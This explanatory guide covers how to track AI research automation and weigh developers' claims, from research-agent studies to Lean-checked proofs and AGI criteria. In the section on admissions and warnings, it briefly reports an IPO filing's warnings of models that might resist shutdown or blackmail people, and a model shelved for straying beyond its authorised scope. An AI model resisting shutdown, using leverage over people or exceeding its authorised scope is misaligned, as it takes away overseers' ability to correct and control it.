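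Because every model does the same task, the results are good for comparing models. They don't show that Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the improvement depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. The task also comes with a goal and a way to measure success, whereas researchers often have to work these out first.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the person's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

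These were all moments when the person had chosen badly. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. On an equal mix of good and bad human decisions, a model with those two success rates would win 42% of the time. The models seem to be getting better at spotting mistakes, but the test doesn't show that they choose better than researchers in general.

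In September, OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. If the same was true in October, when the agents completed 35% of such tasks, they completed fewer than 18% without help. That rate might be too low for a human intern, but a system that costs little and can attempt hundreds of tasks at once could still be useful.

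### Agents on open-ended questions

Outside researchers have tested whether agents can handle a whole research project. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from the data a model was built to handle. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results as if reviewing for a conference.

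Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing credit and full internet access. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors.

The research was much worse. The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the second project, the agent tried a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could exist. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both finished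 with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw most of the same failures. This agent had the opposite problem with money. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, while it was still trying out ideas.

Two research questions are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this. A software fault forced the harness to restart 14 times in one run and five in the other. But the restarts don't explain the poor judgement, because both runs and a repeat in a different harness failed in similar ways.

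Anthropic got a much better result from an open-ended project. It had Claude agents study how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of roughly $18,000. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

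The score probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Anthropic's agents could see whether each experiment had brought them closer to the goal, while those in the other study had to judge what would count as a good answer. How much this matters depends on how much of AI development has a clear score. Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that new ideas as big as the transformer arrive years apart. If so, agents with poor judgement could still speed up AI development a great deal.

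Kirgis and colleagues could not use Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company deliberately limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research. A rival that pays for Fable 5 faces the same limit, but Anthropic's own researchers don't have to. This is some evidence that a developer can keep the benefits of automation to itself.

### Can the gains sustain themselves?

Better algorithms make a more capable AI model, which adds to the developer's research effort and so helps produce even better algorithms. Even if this feedback speeds up research now, progress could slow again as improvements get harder to find. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out how strong the feedback must be to prevent that. They call the acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without growth in staff, chips or other outside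 inputs.

They multiply three numbers, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

- **Return to research effort:** about 1. Algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year, while research effort has also roughly tripled.
- **Effect of better algorithms on capability:** about 6.5. A 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to a model's ECI.
- **Extra research effort from each ECI point:** unknown.

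The last number must therefore exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model one ECI point better than its predecessor must add more than about 15% to the developer's research effort.

To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). That is below the threshold, and the true figure is probably lower still, because the staff probably overestimated their gain.

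The result depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5 and 10 times a year. The next table recalculates the threshold for each estimate, assuming research effort still triples every year. It also includes a twofold gain in productivity, the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Gain needed per ECI point | If AI has doubled productivity (4% per point) | If AI has quadrupled it (9% per point) |
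|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | Too weak | Too weak |
| 3.5 times | 13% | Too weak | Too weak |
| 10 times | 7% | Too weak | Strong enough |

The tenfold estimate is hard to reconcile with the ECI. If training compute grows fourfold and algorithms improve tenfold each year, the best score should rise by 6.5 × ln(40), or about 24 points a year. A threefold improvement in algorithms would give about 16 points, much closer to the trend of 14 points a year.

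A more serious weakness is that 9% is an average over a period when AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight of the 16 points, the recent rate would be 19% per point, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is rising, and note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. Their calculation makes it unlikely that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it is too rough to rule one out in 2027.

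An acceleration could also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency. AI can at most double that, after which progress would depend on parts of the process where AI helps less. Models might also get better at optimising code without improving equally at everything else, which would leave a developer further from AGI than its research speed suggested.

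Faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI is causing it. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) explains that progress can speed up even as each improvement takes more work, if enough people and resources are working in parallel. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration. It and METR estimated increases of 1.7 and 1.9 times, but these include the effect of more compute, on which Anthropic's spending has been quadrupling every year. The part due to AI research help must therefore be smaller, unless something else was slowing the company down.

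### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can't verify the share of code that AI writes or the ratings in Anthropic's index, because both depend on private records. Chan and colleagues suggest that independent groups start with the number of researchers and the division of compute, which they can estimate from public sources. Open-source projects also provide public evidence, though private companies may work differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) compares changes in human review with signs of AI use in leading open-source AI projects up to June 2026.

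Tests like the one by Kirgis and colleagues are the easiest to repeat independently, since they need only a released model, an unpublished question and a willing expert. Repeating them with each new model would show whether agents are getting better at the work they now fail at. Outsiders can also measure how fast each developer's models improve, but that doesn't separate AI's contribution from that of more staff and chips.

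Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to its own staff's, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators could rate a random sample of the work behind the index and compare their ratings with Claude's. Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has also urged other developers to publish similar measurements. These measurements would help rank developers only if all of them used the same method.

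No such standard exists yet, but the proposals of 2026 and the weaknesses of the present figures suggest what one should record:

- **Work:** the share of staff time that AI has replaced, with research, engineering and customer products counted separately.
- **Independence:** the level of automation on a shared scale, with outsiders checking a sample of the ratings.
- **Human help:** success rates and interventions for tasks of each length, including the tasks that agents failed.
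- **Compute:** the amounts spent on experiments, final training runs and running AI researchers.
- **Errors:** how many serious faults got past review and how long they took to find.
- **Results:** the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, measured at regular intervals.

The compute figures would fill the largest gap. Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in one week of July, but Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much any developer spends on running models for research. Without that data, outsiders can't tell how much of the extra research effort comes from AI.

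Cunningham and colleagues also propose an easy way to look for bottlenecks. A developer would ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice as much compute, and with both. If managers said more researchers would hardly help without more compute, adding AI researchers would probably not help much either. The answers would be opinions, but several developers could ask the same questions and publish the results without revealing what they were working on.

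## Checking what developers say

Developers supply much of the evidence on research automation and most of what outsiders know about unreleased models. A tracker can't repeat the work behind developers' claims, but can establish exactly what a developer is claiming, find out who else has checked it, and ask what the developer would lose if it were false.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Many readers took "found" to mean that the model had done new mathematics, when it had done a useful literature search. Thomas Bloom, whose website listed the problems as open, replied that "open" only meant he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published research that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math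 breakthrough that never happened*. Weil deleted the post.

### Seven steps for any statement

1. Restate the claim so that it could be false. Weil's might become "GPT-5 wrote correct proofs for ten problems that nobody had solved in print". A single old paper would disprove it.
2. Identify the system. OpenAI and Anthropic produced most of their mathematical discoveries of autumn 2026 with internal models, so their customers can't assume that the products would do as well.
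3. Ask what the speaker gains. Bloomberg Opinion's *OpenAI’s Latest ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* (2025) linked Weil's post to the hopes that supported OpenAI's $500 billion valuation. A motive doesn't make a claim false, but it makes the company likelier to announce it either way.
4. Ask what a false statement would cost the speaker. Weil's cost him some mockery from rivals.
5. Find out who outside the company has had access, what they saw, who chose them, and whether they could publish bad news.
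6. Look for omissions, such as failed attempts, human help, the cost, or the harder half of the problem.
7. Set a likelihood ratio and update the estimate.

### What a false statement would cost

A company risks much more by putting a false figure in a prospectus than by giving one in an interview. The table assumes that a company would make a given factual claim 90% of the time if it were true. The chances that the company would make the claim if it were false are guesses, and the last column starts from a 20% probability that the claim is true.

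| Where the claim appears | Main cost if it is false | Chance of making it if false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Embarrassment | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Company blog post | Embarrassment and a written record | 30% | 3 | 43% |
| System card | The same, plus fines in some cases | 15% | 6 | 60% |
| Securities prospectus | Lawsuits from investors | 3% | 30 | 88% |

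A system card is the report a developer publishes with a new model, describing the model's abilities, tests and risks. Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law has banned materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million of revenue about every eight minutes, so the damage to its reputation from a violation would probably cost it more than the penalty.

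The liability for a prospectus is far greater. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstated an important fact when it took effect or left out one that investors needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, as they generally would in a suit over a remark in an interview. Directors and the banks that sold the shares may also have to pay unless they can show that they investigated with reasonable care, a defence the company itself doesn't have.

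If a false figure in Anthropic's prospectus came to light and its shares fell 10% below the offering price as a result, buyers of the $81.3 billion offering could claim up to about $8.1 billion.

The American regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, does not vouch for any of this. Anthropic states on the cover of its filing that the Commission has not passed judgement on the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. It is therefore always a mistake to say that the regulator approved these figures. The figures deserve trust because lawsuits would follow if they were wrong.

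The ratio of 30 applies only to hard facts such as quarterly revenue. If a company says it believes AI will transform science, investors have a case only if the company didn't believe this or hid facts that undermined it. Such a statement deserves little more weight in a prospectus than in a blog post. A tracker should also quote the final prospectus, since strict liability doesn't apply to an early draft like the one Anthropic filed in October.

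### Admissions and warnings

When people lie, they usually do it to look better, so a statement that makes the speaker look worse is stronger evidence. OpenAI said in September that people had to step in during more than half of its agents' four-to-eight-hour research tasks. Suppose OpenAI would disclose this 30% of the time if it were true and 2% of the time if the agents needed less help. The disclosure would then be 15 times as likely if true as if false, a much higher ratio than for an ordinary blog post.

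Warnings of danger are harder to classify. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. These risks include models that might "resist shutdown" or blackmail people, and "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Some critics of the industry regard such warnings as promotion, because a product that could threaten humanity must be very powerful, and that appeals to investors. Others think a company wouldn't give its opponents such quotations unless it meant them.

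Securities law offers a more ordinary explanation for Anthropic's warnings. Investors can hardly claim that a company misled them about a risk it described, so its lawyers will want to list every risk. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. Anthropic would therefore have included many of these warnings whether or not its leaders were worried about them.

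Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats making AI do what its developers intend as mostly an ordinary business problem. This counts against the promotion theory, since a company that used fear to sell shares would have had the most reason to do so in this filing. But he also found that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company says it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Anthropic lists the same process among its risks, because a flaw could pass unnoticed from one model to the next.

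General warnings should hardly change an estimate of what a developer's models can do. A specific warning that outsiders can test is stronger evidence, and so is a decision that goes against the company's own interests. OpenAI gave up a product launch when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model strayed beyond its authorised scope, which is better evidence of a real problem than general warnings about risk.

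### What a machine-checked proof settles

Many of the most striking claims of late 2026 were in mathematics, where a computer can check some of the work. The developers wrote their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks every step against a few basic rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel is old-fashioned software that follows its instructions literally. It has little in common with a language model, so it doesn't share a model's tendency to fabricate.

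If the kernel accepts a proof, the final statement follows from the starting assumptions, but that statement may not be the famous problem. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If a programmer carelessly defined "prime" to include every odd number, Lean would accept a very short proof that is valid but doesn't prove the conjecture, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number.

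Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions on 12 November for anyone who hears that a proof has been "checked in Lean". Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber* lists them:

1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a fault in Lean?

The last question is reasonable. In the summer of 2026, a bug in the kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, another famous problem about whole numbers, according to Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* (2026). One safeguard is that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

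A formal proof is also weak evidence that the written proof it accompanies is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 when x is 0, while the original equals 1. When they asked Astra to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the code compiled. Anyone who took the Lean code as a check on the written proof would have accepted a faulty argument for a true result.

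### Discoveries claimed in 2026

A claim that AI has made a discovery implies at least three things: the result is correct, it is new, and the model did the work. Lean can help check only the first. The table shows the status of six such claims in late November or early December 2026, except where it gives another date.

| Claim | System | Who has checked it | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis proved | Internal version of Claude, with an Anthropic mathematician | The Lean and Mathlib communities | Certified, but few people understand it |
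| Navier–Stokes solutions can break down | Unreleased OpenAI model | Outside mathematicians, in part | Probably correct, but less thoroughly checked |
| 722 mathematical manuscripts | The same OpenAI model | Lean for many, nobody for others | No single verdict is possible |
| Yang–Mills theory exists | Unreleased OpenAI model | Five physicists chosen by OpenAI | They accept it, but critics say it doesn't meet the prize's terms |
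| Exponential time hypothesis disproved | One model each from OpenAI and Anthropic | Lean, and a review by computer scientists | Under review at the end of October |
| New enzyme system | Claude | No outside verdict on Claude's share | Credit in dispute since September |

### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-checked claim came from Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a joint statement printed by IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026). Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so nobody had to trust Alpöge's wording. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that it proved Mathlib's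 statement, and several independent checkers accepted it.

The checkers could work this quickly because Alpöge had published everything they needed, which also means that his employer's motives hardly matter. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he made the discovery late on 15 November and asked Dario Amodei whether he could announce it, because Anthropic was about to list its shares. The announcement came the day after trading began. A tracker might find that timing suspicious, but it doesn't affect what the checkers found.

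The certificate covers less than Alpöge claimed. He also announced a proof of a generalised hypothesis about a wider family of functions, but the joint statement endorsed only the proof of the classical one. The certificate also doesn't show how much Alpöge and Claude each contributed. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. That is strong evidence of what Claude can do with an expert, but less so of what it can do alone.

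The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million each for this and six other Millennium Prize Problems, had not decided whether to award the prize. Port explains in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that the institute's rules require publication in a peer-reviewed journal and then a two-year wait. A tracker who waited for the prize would be at least two years late.

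### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is to determine whether smooth fluid motion in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down, with some speed growing without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) included a written proof and a formal one in Lean.

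Press coverage that day was unreliable. Quanta Magazine's headline, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), presented the solution as fact, while Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, complained that OpenAI had announced it on a call with reporters. Neither headline was accurate once the code was public but no outsider had audited it.

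A proof of any one of four statements would solve the official Millennium Prize problem. Under statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, which allow a smooth outside force, solutions can break down. OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, the fluid in the claimed proof starts at rest, and a smooth force sets up a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while its total energy stays finite.

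OpenAI therefore chose a legitimate route, but not the one that many mathematicians care about most. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that they objected to a force designed to cause the breakdown, because they mainly want to know whether a fluid can break down by itself. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University claimed to have proved that it can. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* noted when it reported the announcement that nobody outside their team had checked this proof.

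Outside checks of OpenAI's proof came slowly. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* found no announcement by 20 September of outside confirmation that the formal statements match C and D. In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the Lean code and the paper differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than the result has, while the Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound by a different argument.

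None of this shows either proof is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about the written one. Anders Hansen, who led the work, believes the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs.

A worked estimate shows how much Hansen's opinion is worth. Suppose a tracker began September with a 5% probability that OpenAI had solved the problem, and gave the blog post a ratio of 3. Suppose also that Hansen would back the code 95% of the time if it were right and 5% of the time if it proved the wrong thing:

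- starting odds: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053
- after the announcement: 0.053 × 3 = 0.158, or 14%
- after Hansen's assessment: 0.158 × 19 = 3.0, or 75%

The inputs are guesses, but a critic accepting the main result after looking for faults changes the estimate much more than the company's word does. Even so, in early December people had not verified the Navier–Stokes proof as confidently as the Riemann proof, according to UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*.

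How much the model did unaided is less clear. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, and that another model needed 17 more hours to write the Lean version. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* cites an estimate by Mowshowitz that the agents' output would have cost a customer about $22 million. OpenAI had started after hearing a rumour about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work, which turned out to concern a related problem. Globes reports that Buckmaster suspected the company of using his information without permission and that OpenAI denied it, a dispute that a correct proof can't settle.

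The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published on 6 October need to be judged individually. Many came with Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, as The Next Web reported. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* puts the count at 719. The practical approach is to check a random sample. If experts checked 30 manuscripts and found no serious errors, a tracker could be about 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the collection had serious errors, which would still allow for up to 72 flawed manuscripts.

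### Yang–Mills and the missing mass gap

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the Millennium problem about it requires proving that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and that it has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

On 26 October OpenAI announced existence proofs for Yang–Mills theory, quantum chromodynamics (the theory of the strong nuclear force) and "a unified completion of the Standard Model of particle physics", but it did not release them. It gave the material to five physicists, led by David Gross and named in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026). On 10 November the group said it was satisfied with the Yang–Mills part. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked whether about a million lines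 of Lean code matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

Peter Woit of Columbia University, the most persistent critic, says OpenAI's claim to have solved part of the prize problem is misleading, though he doesn't argue that the code is faulty. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* he quotes the official description of the problem, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, which specifically excludes "weak existence" unless the solver also establishes properties such as the mass gap. Mathematicians prove weak existence by taking a series of ever finer approximations to a theory and showing that some of them converge to a limit. This leaves open whether there is only one limit and what properties it has. Woit says OpenAI has produced this kind of proof.

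He seems to be right about the wording. HeadTopics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reports that the paper accompanying the code acknowledges that the work doesn't prove that the limit is unique or that a mass gap exists. But the result may still be important. Witten, who wrote the exclusion with Jaffe, called the result a "very important milestone", and Jaffe was one of the five reviewers. Witten also said that the proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that no such groundwork exists for the mass gap. The result therefore shows that a model can complete a very long argument using a known approach, but doesn't show that it could have found the approach itself.

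The physicists released the written proof in late November, after complaints about the secrecy. For a month, OpenAI had received publicity for a claim that nobody outside the chosen group could test. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, the physicists' assessments of the other two results were still highly incomplete. Woit also objects that OpenAI's "completion of the Standard Model" has no Higgs field, the part of the Standard Model that gives particles their mass.

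### The exponential time hypothesis

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced on 26 October that their models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy all of a long list of simple conditions. Under the hypothesis, the time needed in the worst cases grows exponentially with n, like 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Disproving it requires an algorithm whose time eventually grows more slowly than 2^(cn), however small c is.

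According to AFP (2026), the hypothesis is that computers must try nearly every possible answer. Computer scientists already had faster methods for 3-SAT, which take roughly 1.31^n steps instead of 2^n. For 100 variables, that is about 5 × 10^11 steps instead of 10^30. These methods still take exponential time, so they don't contradict the hypothesis. Someone who restated the claim using AFP's description would have tested the wrong claim.

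Both companies supplied Lean proofs. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* reports that OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly lower speed than its paper claims, but still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Neither company claims to have solved the more famous question of whether P equals NP, which would require a much faster algorithm.

The second laboratory's announcement adds less evidence than a separate discovery of the same result normally would. The companies dated their proofs to the same day, 16 October, and Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* calls the proofs nearly identical. If the models worked from the same earlier papers, they could also have made the same mistake.

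The reviewers are well placed to find an error in the proofs. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT had long doubted it. AFP reports that all three are helping to organise an independent review. Academics criticised OpenAI for selecting its own experts, including Impagliazzo, before publication. But he and Paturi built much of their careers on the hypothesis, so it would be against their interest to conclude that it is false. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that researchers had not yet verified the proofs at the end of October.

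### The enzyme system

Biology has no equivalent of Lean. Reuters reported on 23 September that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told The New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

"Helped to discover" could be true whether Claude found something new or mainly organised other people's findings. A more testable claim would be that Claude worked out a particular property of the enzymes that nobody had published or told it. To check this, an outsider would need the dated conversations with Claude and the Copenhagen group's own records. Anthropic might well have made its announcement in either case, so the announcement deserves about as much weight as a remark in an interview.

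### What gives outsiders access

Outsiders checked the Riemann proof in a day because they had the code. Most claims about AI depend on private records, which outsiders see only if the law requires disclosure, the company releases them or an employee shares them.

| Source of access | Position in early December 2026 | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | To regulators: very large models, safety tests and serious incidents. To everyone: a summary of the training data |
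| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | To everyone: safety policies and a report on each new frontier model. To the state: serious incidents and risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Safety policies, and serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Evaluators inside companies | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI | Unreleased models and internal records |
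| Whistleblowers | Some legal protection in force | Potentially anything |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026, voluntary | Auditors' findings, if the companies publish them |

Europe's rules are the most useful for finding out which large models exist. A developer must notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the compute used for Grok 4. This requirement took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. However, most of the developers' technical documentation goes to officials and stays confidential.

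California's law requires more disclosure about unreleased models. The largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't see these summaries. From 2027 the state must publish an anonymised annual report on serious incidents, which would show trends but not which companies had the incidents.

Both laws mostly collect a developer's own account. An audit is stronger evidence because someone else examines the records. A bill introduced in Illinois in 2025 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. An audit requirement produces no information until it takes effect, so a tracker's notes should include each law's effective date. Even then, an auditor who checks whether a company follows its safety policy may not assess how capable the company's best model is.

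The White House accord also covers outside auditors, along with internal controls and a board committee. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Nobody can enforce it in court, so a company would face about the same consequences for breaking it as for breaking a promise in a blog post.

Evaluators working inside a company could settle many of the questions that disclosure laws leave open. They could see how many attempts a discovery took, how much help people gave, and whether the unreleased model is as good at other work. Mowshowitz notes that this is the only one of Anthropic's proposals for slowing AI development that the company will carry out without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI has promised to match it. Inside access can still leave gaps, as in the Yang–Mills case, where five eminent physicists had full access for weeks but the public could not see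 the proof and OpenAI's broadest claims went unanswered. A tracker should find out who pays the evaluators, what they may see, and whether the company can delay or veto their reports, as OpenAI could when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

Whistleblowers can disclose information without the company's approval. California protects employees who work on safety if they report a catastrophic danger, and the Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The reward makes lying to investors riskier for a company, because employees who know the true figure have a reason to report it. It does much less to expose exaggerated scientific claims, which may not break securities law.

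## Judging a claim that AGI has been reached

Checkers could settle the Riemann claim quickly because Mathlib already contained an agreed statement of the hypothesis. There is no agreed definition of reaching AGI, so a tracker judging a company's claim to have done so should choose a criterion before looking at the company's results.

### Why the criterion comes first

Jensen Huang has judged AGI by a different standard almost every time he has discussed it. In 2023 he described it as software that could pass tests of normal human intelligence at a reasonably competitive level, according to HotNews' *Inteligența artificială generală a sosit*. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang replied that this had been achieved, adding that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable,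 as Kahn reports. On an earnings call in August he said AGI had arrived "for many tasks" and called such milestones "kind of senseless", according to TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn’t really matter*. Eleven days later he announced that AGI had arrived, without giving a criterion.

Meeting a criterion is much weaker evidence of AGI if the criterion was chosen after the results were known. Suppose there are five independent criteria, and a system that is not AGI has a 20% chance of meeting each one, while a real AGI has a 95% chance. If a tracker names one criterion in advance and the system meets it, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75, which raises a 20% starting probability that the system is AGI to 54%. If the company can instead pick any criterion its model happens to meet, a system that is not AGI will meet at least one 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% of the time, and a real AGI almost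 always will. The ratio is then about 1.5, and the probability rises only to 27%.

Sceptics can make the same mistake in reverse. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and GPT-6 Astra can't. He may well be right, but a system that succeeded at 99.9% of trivial tasks would have about a 63% chance of failing at least one of a thousand such tasks, as would a person with the same error rate.

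A usable criterion for AGI names the system and its settings, the tasks, the people the system must match, the pass mark and the judge. It should also allow for the possibility that a test overrates or underrates the system. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading people's body language. A test-taker can also seem less capable than it is because the procedure is unfamiliar.

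### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter sets the standard as outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", but no one can test this until they define its terms more precisely. "Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages, and "outperform" could refer to quality, speed or cost.

Suppose that 60% of wages pay for work done at a computer, and that a system outperforms people at 70% of that work but at no other work. It then outperforms them at 42% of all work, too little to meet a definition of AGI that requires outperforming people at most work. If the tracker counts only work done at a computer, the figure is 70% and the system meets the definition.

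Labour economists could run the test with employers' help. They would draw a random sample of tasks from many occupations, weight them by wages, give them to the system and to experienced workers, and have judges grade the results without knowing which came from the system. This would be expensive, and it would still miss unpaid work. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that the definition values productivity above care, responsibility and ethical judgement. She also criticises OpenAI's other definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", for not specifying which humans, or smarter at what.

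### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

Google DeepMind has proposed two criteria. The first, in the 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, separates how broad a system is from how well it performs. A general system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Its performance then falls into one of five levels:

- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
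- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult
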